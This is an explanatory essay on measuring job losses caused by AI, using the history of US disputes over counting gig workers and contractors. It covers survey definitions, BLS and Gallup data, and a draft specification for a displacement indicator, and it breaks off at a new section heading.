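# Building indicators of AI job displacement: lessons from the disputes over counting gig workers

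## The two counting problems

An indicator of AI job displacement is a number that an agency, company or research group publishes regularly to show how much work people have lost because of artificial intelligence (AI). By the end of 2026 the United States had several, and their results conflicted. American agencies and economists have had a similar problem since the 1990s in counting people who work outside ordinary employment, such as freelancers, temps, day laborers and, later, drivers and couriers who get their jobs through a phone app. Their estimates differed widely, and for years experts could not agree on whether this workforce was even growing. Researchers have since worked out much of what went wrong, so the history is useful to anyone building an AI indicator or deciding whether to trust one.

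### Words for work

An employee is on a firm's payroll and earns a wage or salary, as a hospital nurse does. US laws on minimum wages, unemployment insurance and workplace injuries protect employees but generally do not protect other workers. A self-employed person works in their own business, like the owner of a corner restaurant. An independent contractor is a self-employed person who sells services to clients and is on nobody's payroll, like an illustrator who bills three magazines for separate drawings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official US employment and unemployment figures, reported that nearly two-thirds of self-employed people were independent contractors in July 2023 (*Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary*, 2024).

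Gig work means short jobs that people do as contractors, whether or not they find them through an app. An Uber driver who works Friday nights and a laborer who waits in a convenience-store parking lot for a builder to come by are both gig workers. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring the Gig Economy* that journalists and scholars use the phrase both for loosely structured work in general and for app work alone. They count freelancers, day laborers and platform workers (people who claim tasks through an online intermediary) as gig workers, but not shop owners or temps.

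A contingent job is one that is temporary or that the worker does not expect to last, whatever its legal form. In the examples in BLS's *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note*, a person whom a school hires for six months to cover a teacher's paternity leave holds a contingent job, but a student who plans to quit a fast-food job when the school year ends does not, because the restaurant will give the job to somebody else.

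BLS counts four groups of workers as having an "alternative work arrangement": independent contractors; on-call workers, such as substitute teachers; workers paid by a temporary help agency, such as a clerk on loan to an office; and workers supplied by a contract firm, such as a guard whom a security company posts at a client's building. The classification depends on who pays the worker and on what terms, not on how long the job lasts. Someone who has freelanced for twenty years is therefore in an alternative arrangement but not a contingent job, while someone a store hires directly for the Christmas rush is in a contingent job but not an alternative arrangement. In 2023, only 4.1 percent of independent contractors were also contingent, compared with 54.8 percent of temporary agency workers.

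### Three kinds of source

In a household survey, interviewers ask people about their own work and often about the work of others in the home. The main American one is the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts every month for BLS among about 60,000 households. It is the source of the unemployment rate. BLS occasionally adds a set of questions on nonstandard work, the Contingent Worker Supplement (CWS). A household survey can reach anyone, whether or not they are on a payroll, but the answers depend on what people think of as a job. Abraham and colleagues point out that the CPS employment questions do not always prompt respondents to mention work outside a conventional job or business.

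The employer survey that matters most for AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which has included questions on AI use since October 2023. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses, around 10 percent of the sample, responded when the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026. Firms know their own payrolls well, but surveys that ask them for headcounts usually leave out people who work for the firm without being on its payroll.

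Administrative data are records that governments keep to run a program and that statisticians reuse. They include tax returns; the 1099 forms on which firms and platforms report payments to people who are not their employees; unemployment insurance files; and WARN notices, the advance warnings of mass layoffs that larger US employers must give by law. These records don't depend on people's memory, as survey answers do, and they cover the program broadly. But they contain only what the program needs, and researchers get them late. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, Mary Beech puts the delay at four to six months for the wage records that link workers to employers, and at a year or more for tax data. The wage records also list workers' industry but not their occupation,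 so a researcher can see that an insurer's workforce shrank but not whether programmers or claims clerks left.

### The gig dispute

Worry about insecure work was already common in the late 1980s and 1990s, and BLS responded with the first CWS in February 1995. It repeated the supplement in 1997, 1999, 2001 and 2005, but then not for another twelve years. Uber and TaskRabbit both started during that gap, and the press ran many stories about the end of the steady job, but there was no official figure to compare them with.

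In 2015 two economists, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, ran a survey modeled on the CWS. It seemed to show that the share of Americans in alternative work arrangements had jumped since 2005, and the result became the standard evidence for a gig boom, though Katz and Krueger later reduced their estimate of the increase. BLS ran the CWS again in May 2017 and July 2023 and found no boom either time. The table gives the full official series, as a percentage of all employed people, from BLS's *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024).

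| Survey | Independent contractors | On-call workers | Temporary agency workers | Contract firm workers | Contingent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1995 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Feb 1997 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Feb 1999 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Feb 2001 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Feb 2005 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| May 2017 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
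| Jul 2023 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

The contractor share rose most between 2001 and 2005, before ride-hailing apps existed. It fell by half a point over the years when the apps spread, and by 2023 it was back at its 2005 level of 7.4 percent, or 11.9 million people. Half-point changes are weak evidence in any case. BLS warns that it held the surveys in three different months, that it does not know how seasonal such work is, and that it changed the questions in 2023.

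The table also misses some gig work because it covers only each person's main job. An accountant who delivers meals on weekends appears in it as an ordinary employee. BLS first asked about second jobs in 2023 and found 1.9 million people who were independent contractors in theirs. In 2017 it had tried to measure work done through apps, but the questions did not work as intended and it had to replace them. The series is still strong evidence against a large shift of Americans' main jobs into contracting.

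In the CPS and other household surveys, the self-employed share of the workforce had drifted downward since at least the mid-1990s, but work outside employment kept growing in tax data, partly because people report some work to the tax authorities that they never mention to an interviewer. Both camps could therefore cite official data, and they still can. In August 2026 Equitable Growth described contractors and platform workers as a growing share of the US workforce. Beech's source is a Census Bureau article on businesses without employees, a series the Bureau builds largely from tax records. The CWS supports the same claim if the comparison starts in 2017 but contradicts it if it starts in 2005.

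### The AI dispute

The evidence on AI and jobs is similarly hard to reconcile. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the job cuts that US employers announce each month. It counted 692,510 from January through November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025, as Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Yet almost all firms surveyed report no effect on staffing. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment at their firms over the past three years. Census Bureau researchers, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*,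 found AI-related decreases in employment at only 2 percent of firms. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file WARN notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. More than 160 companies had filed by the spring of 2026, and none had blamed AI or automation, National Law Review reported.

These facts conflict less than they seem to. Challenger counts jobs, and a few very large companies can supply most of the total, while a percentage of firms gives a bakery with five workers the same weight as a national bank. Challenger's tally also consists of plans, which may change. The November report included news of Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, four years away. The total is also small, since 142,393 jobs are less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly 160 million people at work in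 the United States. The economy could lose that many jobs to AI while nearly every executive truthfully reported no effect. The numbers could still be wrong, because employers may overstate AI's role in an announcement and understate it on a state form, and the three figures alone can't show whether they do.

Gig work and AI both spread faster than the agencies could adapt their surveys. BLS ran no supplement while the gig apps were spreading, and its first attempt at questions about them failed. The standard BTOS question on AI is whether a firm uses it, yes or no, so the answers cannot distinguish a company where two people draft emails with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its call center around one. The Census Bureau also holds records that trace workers from job to job, but as Beech notes, it has not linked the BTOS answers to them, so nobody can see what happened to the staff of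 the firms that answered yes.

Groups with a stake in the number of gig workers quickly produced their own figures. A platform company gains if people think of gig work as the future, and a labor rights campaigner gains if they think of it as a spreading danger, so a large number suits both. The interests around AI are more varied. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that automation has made staff unnecessary than that sales are poor, but may not want to put that explanation on a government form. Challenger sells services to companies that are cutting jobs. None of this shows that any particular figure is wrong, but it is a reason to ask who produced a figure and what the people who supplied the answers stood to gain.

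The two problems overlap, because an agency that counts contractors badly will also miss some of the displacement among them. Unemployment claims mostly come from employees, and WARN notices cover neither contractors nor small employers. If a freelance translator's clients all switch to machine translation, she has clearly lost her living to AI, but she will not appear in any layoff notice or announcement, and probably not in any benefit claim.

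In one respect, counting gig workers is a poor guide to measuring AI displacement. Gig work is a status that a person has. A driver knows whether they drove for Uber last week, and the company's payment records can confirm it. People do misreport their status. About 15 percent of the independent contractors whom BLS counted in 2023, some 1.8 million people, had been classified as wage and salary workers from their answers to the basic monthly questions. But there is still a correct answer, and a better question or a matching tax record can bring a statistician closer to it.

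To say that AI displaced workers is to say that it caused their job losses. A company with a hundred customer-service agents might install a chatbot in the spring, lose its largest client in the summer and dismiss twenty agents in the fall. The number of agents AI displaced is the number who would have remained without the chatbot minus the number who did remain, and no payroll file or tax form records the first figure. The dismissed agents can only guess at it, and the manager who chose them may disagree with another manager at the company.

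The CWS does include a small hypothetical of this sort. To find out whether a job is contingent, BLS asks employees whether they could stay as long as they wished, assuming the economy does not change and they perform adequately. Most people can answer because the question is about an understanding between them and their employer. Whether they would still have a job if AI did not exist is harder to answer, because it depends on decisions that other people made, for reasons they may never have heard. An employer can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. Beech found no single source that reliably identifies when firms do this. The person who would have filled the vacancy does not know it ever existed, so no interviewer can ask about it.

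## Decide exactly what is being counted

Federal analysts used answers from BLS's 2005 CWS survey to produce four counts of "contingent" workers, ranging from 1.8 to 30.6 percent of employed people. *Contingent Workforce* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports all four. BLS's strictest definition of "temporary," which excludes the self-employed, gives 1.8 percent, and its loosest gives 4.1 percent. What GAO calls the core group makes up 5.6 percent and consists of agency temps, temps hired directly by a firm, on-call workers and day laborers. GAO's broadest definition, which gives 30.6 percent, also includes independent contractors and ordinary part-time employees, so it counts a librarian who has worked twenty hours a week at the same branch for fifteen years.

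The largest of these figures is seventeen times the smallest, although the people and their answers were the same. GAO's later report, *Work Arrangements* (2023), still showed federal estimates of nonstandard work ranging from under 5 percent to over 30 percent.

Definitions also explain most of the gap between official and private figures. Upwork (2015), a freelancing platform, announced with the Freelancers Union that 53.7 million Americans, 34 percent of the workforce, were freelancing. In BLS data, about 10 percent of workers were self-employed. Lawrence Mishel's *Freelancing is not becoming Americans' main source of income*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, compares the two figures. The private survey counted anyone who had done any freelance work in the previous twelve months, including people with full-time jobs. Mishel used the 2014 edition, which also put freelancers at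 34 percent, and kept only respondents with no employer and no staff, since they were the ones plausibly living on freelance income. That left 13.5 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the closest BLS category, self-employed people without paid employees.

So the choice of whom to count explained nearly four-fifths of the original gap. Of the remaining 8.3 million people, Mishel could trace only about 1.6 million to the survey's longer reference period. Question wording may explain some of the rest, since Abraham, Hershbein and colleagues (2023), in *The Independent Contractor Workforce*, found that probing questions nearly doubled the share of workers identified as contractors on their main job, to about 15 percent.

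### The choices behind a gig figure

The CWS classifies people by their main job, the one in which they usually work the most hours. By that measure, 7.4 percent of employed people were independent contractors in 2023. BLS's *Employed people with alternative and traditional work arrangements by contingent status* gives a total of 16.3 million people, or 10.1 percent, for all four alternative arrangements. Adding people who were contractors in a second job, using figures from BLS's *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), would raise the contractor share to 8.5 percent at most, or slightly less if some people contract in both jobs.

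Side work looks much more common in the yearly household survey by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Gig Work* reports that 20 percent of adults did some gig activity in the month before the 2024 survey. Only 21 percent of them, or about 4 percent of all adults, called it their main job. Many did not think of it as a job, since 28 percent of those who reported a gig had also said that they did no work for pay that month.

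The reference period matters nearly as much, because people move in and out of this work. The JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, looked for payments from 128 online platforms in the checking accounts of 39 million customers. In March 2018, 1.6 percent had received a payment that month, and 4.5 percent had received one in the past year. Both figures cover the same accounts and platforms, so the difference comes from the reference period alone.

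Surveys of informal work, such as babysitting or odd jobs for cash, also seem to yield higher figures when they cover a longer period. Abraham and colleagues cite one survey in which 18.5 percent of adults were doing such work at the time, another in which 28 percent had done some in the past month, and a third in which 36 percent had done some in the past six months. But separate teams ran the surveys with their own questionnaires and samples, two in 2015 and one in 2016, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 18.5 to 36 percent comes from the longer period. All three used online panels, whose members may be more likely than other people to do informal work.

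Gig work can also be defined by the worker's legal status or by the kind of work they do. Tax researchers use legal status. *Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2022) found that around 12 percent of the 2018 workforce did contract work that year. The Federal Reserve uses the kind of work, and it counts a broad range of activities. In 2024, 13 percent of adults had sold things, mostly items they already owned, such as used clothing, while 9 percent had done short tasks such as driving or handyman work. But the Federal Reserve's survey does not count a temp agency clerk as a gig worker, although BLS classifies that job as an alternative arrangement.

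The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, used a broader definition. According to the Gig Economy Data Hub, a website that compares these sources, McKinsey included selling and renting, and even some standard full-time jobs that have features of independent work. The site's *How many gig workers are there?* lists McKinsey's survey among several broad ones whose results range from 25 to 43 percent of the workforce.

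A count of app work alone is far smaller. BLS estimated that 1.0 percent of workers did paid tasks through an app or website in one week of May 2017. The JPMorgan Chase Institute also got 1.0 percent for that month, once it left out selling and renting. The match is weaker evidence that both figures are about right than the Institute took it to be, because the bank's figure covers a month and often a whole family's account, so it ought to be higher than a weekly count of individuals. The two sources also differ on who these people are. In BLS's data, 70 percent of app workers called the work their main job, whereas in the bank's data it was a sideline that brought in less than $1,000 a month on average. Use of the apps has since grown, and *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) found about 5.6 million people with tax forms from platforms in 2023.

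Most surveys set no minimum earnings, so a single sale or ride is enough to count someone as a gig worker. The Federal Reserve's 2024 survey would count someone who only sold an old coat. Among people with gigs in that survey, 70 percent spent less than five hours a week on them. Tax records can leave out people who earned much more. Before 2021, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub, platforms had to file their usual form, the 1099-K, only for workers who earned more than $20,000 a year from them, so a driver who made $15,000 could be missing.

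Finally, these sources use different denominators for their percentages. The 2014 freelance survey covered people aged 18 and over, but its sponsors applied the resulting percentage to the whole labor force, which includes unemployed people and people as young as 16. Mishel applied it to employed adults instead, which lowered the estimate from 53 million freelancers to 49.2 million.

| Source and year of data | Who counts | Period | Result |
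|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, CWS, 2023 | Independent contractors, main job | Week | 7.4% of employed people |
| BLS, CWS, 2023 | All four alternative arrangements, main job | Week | 10.1% of employed people |
| Federal Reserve, 2024 | Anyone who sold or rented things or did short tasks for money | Month | 20% of adults |
| Federal Reserve, 2024 | Anyone who did short tasks through an app or website | Month | 4% of adults |
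| Freelancers Union and Upwork, 2015 | Anyone who did any freelance work | Year | 34% of the labor force |
| McKinsey Global Institute, from the Gig Economy Data Hub | Anyone who did independent work, sold or rented things | Year | Within 25–43% of the workforce, the range for broad surveys |
| JPMorgan Chase Institute, 2018 | Account holders with income from any of 128 platforms | Month | 1.6% of account holders |
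| JPMorgan Chase Institute, 2018 | The same | Year | 4.5% of account holders |
| Tax data, Garin and colleagues, 2018 | Contract workers | Year | About 12% of the workforce |
| GAO, narrowest, 2005 | Temporary jobs, without the self-employed | Week | 1.8% of employed people |
| GAO, broadest, 2010 | Temps, contractors and part-time employees, among others | Week | 40.4% of employed people |

The estimates cover different years, but that explains little of the gap between them. For 2017, BLS estimated that 10.1 percent of workers were in alternative arrangements. For the same year, the Federal Reserve estimated that 31 percent of adults did gig work, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *Survey of Household Economic Decisionmaking*, and the Freelancers Union and Upwork estimated that 36 percent of workers freelanced, according to Pollack and Steward (2017).

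### The same thousand workers

A hypothetical town has 1,000 workers. In their main jobs, 70 are independent contractors, 30 are on-call, agency or contract-firm workers, and 900 are ordinary employees. Of those employees, 50 did a side gig last week, and another 120 did none last week but at least one in the past year.

Counting only the 70 people whose main job is contract work gives 7 percent of the 1,000 workers. Adding the 30 in other alternative arrangements gives 10 percent. Counting anyone who did contract work last week, even as a side gig, gives 12 percent, because it adds 50 people with side gigs to the 70 contractors. Applying the same definition to a full year gives 24 percent, because it also includes 120 occasional workers. Counting everyone in any of these groups gives 27 percent.

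A minimum for earnings would change the figure again. If 100 of the 170 people with side gigs made less than $1,000 from them in the year, a $1,000 minimum would lower the figure from 24 percent to 14 percent.

The right figure depends on how it will be used. A legislator designing health coverage for people without an employer needs something near the 7. A tax agency counting the people who should report extra income needs the 24. In the gig dispute, people mistook figures like the 24 for evidence of how Americans earn their living, which was Mishel's main complaint about the freelance surveys.

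### What it means for a firm to use AI

Estimates of AI use have the same problem, even before anyone tries to measure its effect on jobs. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, Goldschlag compared estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in 2025. They ranged from 9 to 78 percent.

The 9 percent is the yearly average from the original BTOS question, which asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. A dental practice whose receptionist wrote job ads with a chatbot could fairly answer no. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and the share rose from 10 to 17 percent. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, measures the share of its customers that pay for AI subscriptions or tools, which rose from 26 percent in January 2025 to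 48 percent by February 2026. Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses, and a firm whose staff use only free chatbots would not be counted.

In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78 percent of American firms used at least one technology from a list that included robots and autonomous vehicles. Only 54 percent used language models to generate text.

The definition of AI use matters because one obvious way to measure displacement is to compare jobs at firms that use AI with jobs at firms that don't. A warehouse operator with robots but no chatbots could fall into either group, depending on which definition the researcher used.

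### Ways to lose work

AI displacement is a loss of work that would not have occurred without AI, but work can be lost in several ways. Suppose an insurer buys software that drafts its claims letters. Over the next year it lays off 20 clerks. Ten others quit or retire, and the insurer leaves their posts unfilled. It had planned to hire 15 clerks for a new office but drops the plan before advertising the jobs. It cuts 30 of the remaining clerks from five days a week to four and lowers the hourly pay of the rest. It lets the contracts of eight freelance writers lapse, each of whom had given it half their working time. It also hires 12 people to check the software's output.

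The insurer could truthfully report 20 layoffs. Its payroll has shrunk by 18 people, because the 12 hires offset some of the 30 departures. It has lost 30 of its old posts, or 45 jobs if we include those the new office would have added. The shorter weeks are equivalent to another six full-time jobs and the lapsed contracts to four, which brings the total to 55. Subtracting the 12 new jobs leaves 43. None of these numbers includes the pay cut, which has to be measured in dollars.

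Each kind of loss also shows up in different data. Layoffs can appear in WARN notices and company announcements. Shorter hours appear in the CPS, and Goldschlag cites a CPS study by Dominski and Lee that found shorter hours and lower employment in occupations more exposed to AI. Lapsed contracts are harder to find. Stevens (2025), which Goldschlag also cites, used Ramp's payment records to get a partial view of them. Firms that relied more on online freelance marketplaces cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. These records can't show whether the freelancers found other clients.

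Much of the argument about AI and young workers concerns jobs that employers don't refill or never advertise, and these leave the least evidence. Researchers look for them in job advertisements, but a drop in advertisements doesn't show whether employers left existing jobs empty or didn't add new ones. Ordinary caution about the economy would also reduce job advertisements.

### Gross and net, tasks and jobs

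A gross count includes only the jobs that AI removed, while a net count subtracts the jobs it added. In the BTOS results that Goldschlag summarizes, the few firms that said AI had changed their employment split about evenly between increases and decreases. A net figure based on those answers would be close to zero, but a gross figure would not.

The net figure is useful to a forecaster who wants to know how AI affects total employment. The gross figure matters more to a retraining program, because the new jobs rarely go to the people who lost theirs. Autor and Thompson make this point in *Beyond Job Displacement* about new kinds of expertise, which typically benefit different workers from those whose skills have lost their value.

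BLS already surveys employers each month about openings, hires, quits and layoffs, and Goldschlag proposes that it also ask how many hires and separations were due to the firm's use of AI. This would be better than asking only whether employment changed, but it would still miss the insurer's dropped plan for a new office.

Task counts are the easiest to misread. Goldschlag cites an estimate by Briggs and Kodnani (2023) that AI could automate 25 percent of work tasks. That does not mean a quarter of jobs will disappear, because most jobs consist of many tasks and employers can rearrange the ones that remain. In the BTOS data, 10 percent of the firms that used AI had used it to replace workers' tasks, and 11 percent had created new tasks. Fewer than one firm in five used AI at all, so the firms that replaced tasks were about 2 percent of all firms, and 71 percent of them said they had replaced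 only a small number.

Even when machines take over tasks, the number of jobs can rise or fall. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed over about forty years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent while their wages rose by 39 percent. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their wages fell by 13 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Software took over the accounting clerks' simple filing and arithmetic, so the remaining work needed more skill and fewer people qualified for it. Scanners and inventory systems took over the difficult part of the inventory clerks' job, so more people could do the remaining work, and it paid less.

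The comparison is about older software, and online retail must have created many of the inventory jobs even without the scanners. Still, an indicator that counted only lost jobs would have recorded the accounting clerks as the losers and missed the inventory clerks, even though it was their pay that fell.

### One indicator, written out

Anyone building an indicator should settle these choices in writing before collecting data, so that readers can tell what a change in the number means. Here is a specification for one possible indicator, the number of payroll jobs lost to employers' own use of AI.

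| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One payroll job, full-time or part-time |
| Event | The employer lays off the person in the job and does not replace them within six months, or leaves the job empty for six months after they quit or retire |
| Population | All private US employers with at least one employee. The percentage is of all their payroll jobs at the start of the quarter |
| Period | The calendar quarter in which the person left |
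| Standard of cause | The employer would have kept the job filled if it had not adopted AI |
| Comparison case | The same employer in the same quarter, with the same market around it but without its AI tools |

The insurer would add 30 jobs to this count, assuming the software caused all 30 losses. Its 12 new jobs would go on a separate line beside the total so that readers could work out the net figure. The definition excludes the shorter weeks, the pay cut, the lapsed contracts and the abandoned office. These are real losses, and leaving them out is a drawback of choosing a unit that employers can count. An agency that wants to cover freelancers should build a second indicator for them rather than broaden this one.

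The six-month wait is a judgment. A shorter wait would count jobs that were merely slow to fill, and a longer one would delay the figure further. Even with six months, each quarter's total would be provisional for another two quarters. The specification also needs a definition of AI, because the 78 percent figure depended so much on robots. A workable definition is software that uses trained models to produce text, images, speech, computer code or predictions, whether or not the firm pays for it.

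The standard of cause will change the count more than any other part of the definition. The company described earlier dismissed 20 agents after it installed a chatbot and lost its largest client. If it would have dismissed 15 of them over the lost client alone, then AI displaced five under the rule above. If AI only had to contribute to the decision, which is roughly the standard on New York's layoff form, the company could report all 20. If AI had to be the main reason, the company could report none.

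The comparison case also needs defining, because "without AI" can mean without it at this firm or without it anywhere. A tutoring company that never adopted AI but closed because its students switched to chatbots lost its jobs to AI only in the second sense, so this indicator would leave those jobs out. The second meaning is closer to what most people worry about, but nobody can observe an economy without AI, whereas researchers can look for similar firms that have not adopted it. That comparison is still imperfect, because if firms with AI take customers from firms without it, the firms without it will shrink too, and job losses at the firms with AI will look smaller than they are.

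## Write the question and choose who answers it

A clear definition does not guarantee a good count. In 2017 BLS wanted to count people who find short jobs through a website or app that both connects them with customers and handles the payment. An Uber driver qualifies, but someone who finds yard work on Craigslist does not, because Craigslist does not handle the payment. A barista who makes drinks that customers order by phone does not qualify either. In the CWS that May, 3.3 percent of employed people appeared to do such work, but the figure fell to 1.0 percent after BLS staff reviewed the yes answers one by one.

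### How the 2017 questions failed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own account of the failure in *Electronically mediated work* (2018). BLS had room for only four new questions, at the end of a long interview. One asked about tasks done in person and one about tasks done entirely online, and each had a follow-up about whether the work was a main job, a second job or something extra. The interviewer described the arrangement, gave a few examples, and asked whether this described any work the person had done last week. The in-person examples were driving people in your own car, delivering something and doing household chores, and the online ones included data entry, translation and graphic design.

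People should have answered yes only if several conditions were all met, but many responded only to the examples. When BLS staff listened to about 100 recorded interviews, they heard "Yes, I drive my car to work" and "Yes, I'm a graphic designer." The people recorded as finding in-person work through an app included a surgeon at a large hospital, a local police officer and a vice president of a major bank. Interviewers had prepared with an hour of self-study, and some repeated only the examples when a person hesitated. A few talked people out of a correct no with prompts such as "but you do use a computer, don't you?"

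BLS had seen signs of this in testing. In 24 laboratory interviews, four of the 14 people who said yes to the in-person question were wrong, and so were all three who said yes to the online question. BLS revised the wording but lacked the time and money to test the new version. It had also recruited its test subjects partly through ads aimed at workers for companies such as Uber and TaskRabbit, so it learned little about how a surgeon would answer.

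To repair the data, five staff members heard each person's job description, employer and industry read aloud, and each judged independently whether the work fit. They rejected a yes if all five thought it wrong, or if four did and the fifth was unsure. Yes answers fell from 912 to 277 on the in-person question and from 963 to 208 on the online question. They also checked about 175 of the most suspicious no answers and found only nine mistakes.

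Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, calculated that BLS had changed the answers of 69 percent of the people who said yes to either question to no. The error rate was almost the same whether people answered for themselves (68 percent) or someone else in the household answered for them (70 percent), so the questions were mainly at fault. The corrected figure is also approximate, because BLS had job descriptions for nearly all main jobs but only a quarter of second jobs, and had to accept most of the remaining yes answers as they stood.

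The error rate among the people interviewed was low. BLS asked about 46,000 people the questions. Roughly 1,580 said yes to at least one, and about 460 of those answers were confirmed by the review. So about 1,100 of the 45,500 people who had not done app work said that they had, which is 2.5 percent. But only about 1 percent of workers had done app work, so the wrong yes answers outnumbered the right ones by more than two to one. The same error rate would hardly matter for something common, such as owning a car, but any survey question about jobs lost to AI will have this problem as long as such losses are rare.

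### Contractors who "work for" their clients

Surveys can also miss people who belong in the count. Abraham and colleagues studied this error among independent contractors, starting with six focus groups in and around a Midwestern city. The 22 participants typically spoke of "working for" their clients. One woman had been an unpaid intern, a salaried employee and then a contractor at the same auction house, and she said she had worked for it in all three roles. A freelance journalist told people he worked for the local newspaper because the accurate version took too long to explain. In a later test interview, a dog walker with five clients believed she had five employers.

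The usual labels did not help. Some participants thought "self-employed" suggested a person who couldn't get a proper job. Many associated "independent contractor" with the building trades, and some took "gig work" to mean playing music.

These habits of speech matter because the CPS sorts workers by asking whether they were employed by government, a private company or a nonprofit organization, or were self-employed. An engineer who contracts for a single firm can reasonably answer "a private company," and the survey then records the engineer as an employee.

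Abraham and colleagues tested how often this happens by adding 14 questions to a Gallup telephone survey. Between May 2018 and March 2019, Gallup interviewed about 61,000 adults. It first asked whether they had been "employed by an employer" in the past seven days. It immediately asked those who said yes one of two follow-up questions, chosen at random. One asked whether they were an employee or an independent contractor, independent consultant or freelance worker. The other asked, "Did this employer take any taxes out of your pay?" Employers must withhold taxes from employees but not from contractors.

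Among people who said they worked for an employer, 9.9 percent turned out to be contractors on at least one job, and 8.0 percent on their main job. The mistake was most common among people who worked few hours or had more than one job. A third of those who worked fewer than 15 hours a week for employers were contractors on at least one job, as were 38 percent of those who reported two employers.

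Among apparent employees, 10.9 percent were contractors according to the question with labels and 8.9 percent according to the tax question, so the result does not depend on one choice of words. The answers differed more for workers aged 18 to 24, with 11.8 percent counted as contractors using the labels and 17.9 percent using the tax question. Some of them may have been employees whose bosses paid them in cash, and the tax question would misclassify them as contractors.

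Once Abraham and colleagues had moved these people to the right category, 14.8 percent of workers were contractors on their main job, compared with 6.9 percent by the same calculation in the 2017 CWS. White workers are the most likely to be contractors in the CWS, but Black and Hispanic workers are in the corrected Gallup data, because interviewers had more often recorded Black and Hispanic contractors as employees.

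### Fifteen percent or seven?

The CWS also checks for contractors whom the monthly survey has recorded as employees, but it found that they made up only 1.0 percent of workers, compared with Gallup's 6.7 percent. It probably misses some. Through 2017, BLS described a contractor to these workers as someone who finds their own customers, which doesn't fit an Uber driver or a consultant with one long-standing client. BLS did not ask on-call workers or day laborers the contractor question. The question came well after the one about the person's employer, and another member of the household gave about half the answers.

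Tax records support the idea of an undercount. Abraham and colleagues cite a study that matched people's answers in a related household survey with their tax returns for 2015. About 5 million people had reported only wages to the interviewer but only self-employment income to the tax authorities, and 1.4 million had done the reverse.

The best argument for the CWS figure is that only 8 to 10 percent of the people Gallup tried to reach answered. Gallup weighted its sample to match the population by age, sex, race, education and region, but that cannot correct for freelancers being more willing to talk to a pollster. They may have been more willing, since other self-employed people, such as shop owners, also made up twice as large a share of Gallup's sample as of the CWS (8.1 percent against 4.0). Confusion over "working for" a client can't explain that difference, though Gallup's question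 about even an hour of self-employment explains part of it.

In the 2023 CWS, BLS dropped the phrase about finding customers, but the contractors it found among apparent employees were still only about 1.1 percent of workers. So that phrase was probably not the main reason Gallup found more. The likelier explanations are the immediate follow-up, the forced choice between two categories, people answering for themselves, and Gallup's sample.

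The CWS figure is probably too low and Gallup's may well be too high. BLS could narrow the range by giving a random half of its sample the Gallup follow-up directly after the question about the employer. Because both halves come from the same sample, comparing them would show how much of the gap the question accounts for.

### Finding the second job

Katz and Krueger ran a smaller experiment on side work with 2,291 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They first asked, much as the CPS does, whether people had had more than one job or business the previous week, and 39 percent said yes. Then they asked about any gigs or other small paid jobs that people had left out. Of those who had said no to the first question, 61 percent now reported some work. Counting them would raise the share with more than one job to 77 percent.

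That number does not describe Americans in general, because Katz and Krueger deliberately chose a site full of people who do odd jobs, and many of the forgotten jobs were tasks on the site itself. Also, about a tenth of the people who first reported several jobs later said they had only one, and removing them lowers the 77 percent to 73. Still, the experiment shows that many people do not think of small paid tasks when an interviewer says "job."

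The Gallup survey is better evidence of how common this is. It found that 19.0 percent of workers had second jobs, compared with 5.2 percent in the 2017 CWS. Most of the difference was in self-employment and informal work. The two surveys were much closer on second jobs as an employee, at 5.1 and 3.6 percent.

The extra prompts in the Gallup and Mechanical Turk surveys worked because they were about things people had seen or done, such as a deduction from a paycheck or a task completed on Tuesday. In 2017, BLS instead asked people to compare their work with an unfamiliar definition in several parts. It is even harder for people to say whether they lost their job because of AI, since that requires a judgment about cause.

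### Who knows why a job went

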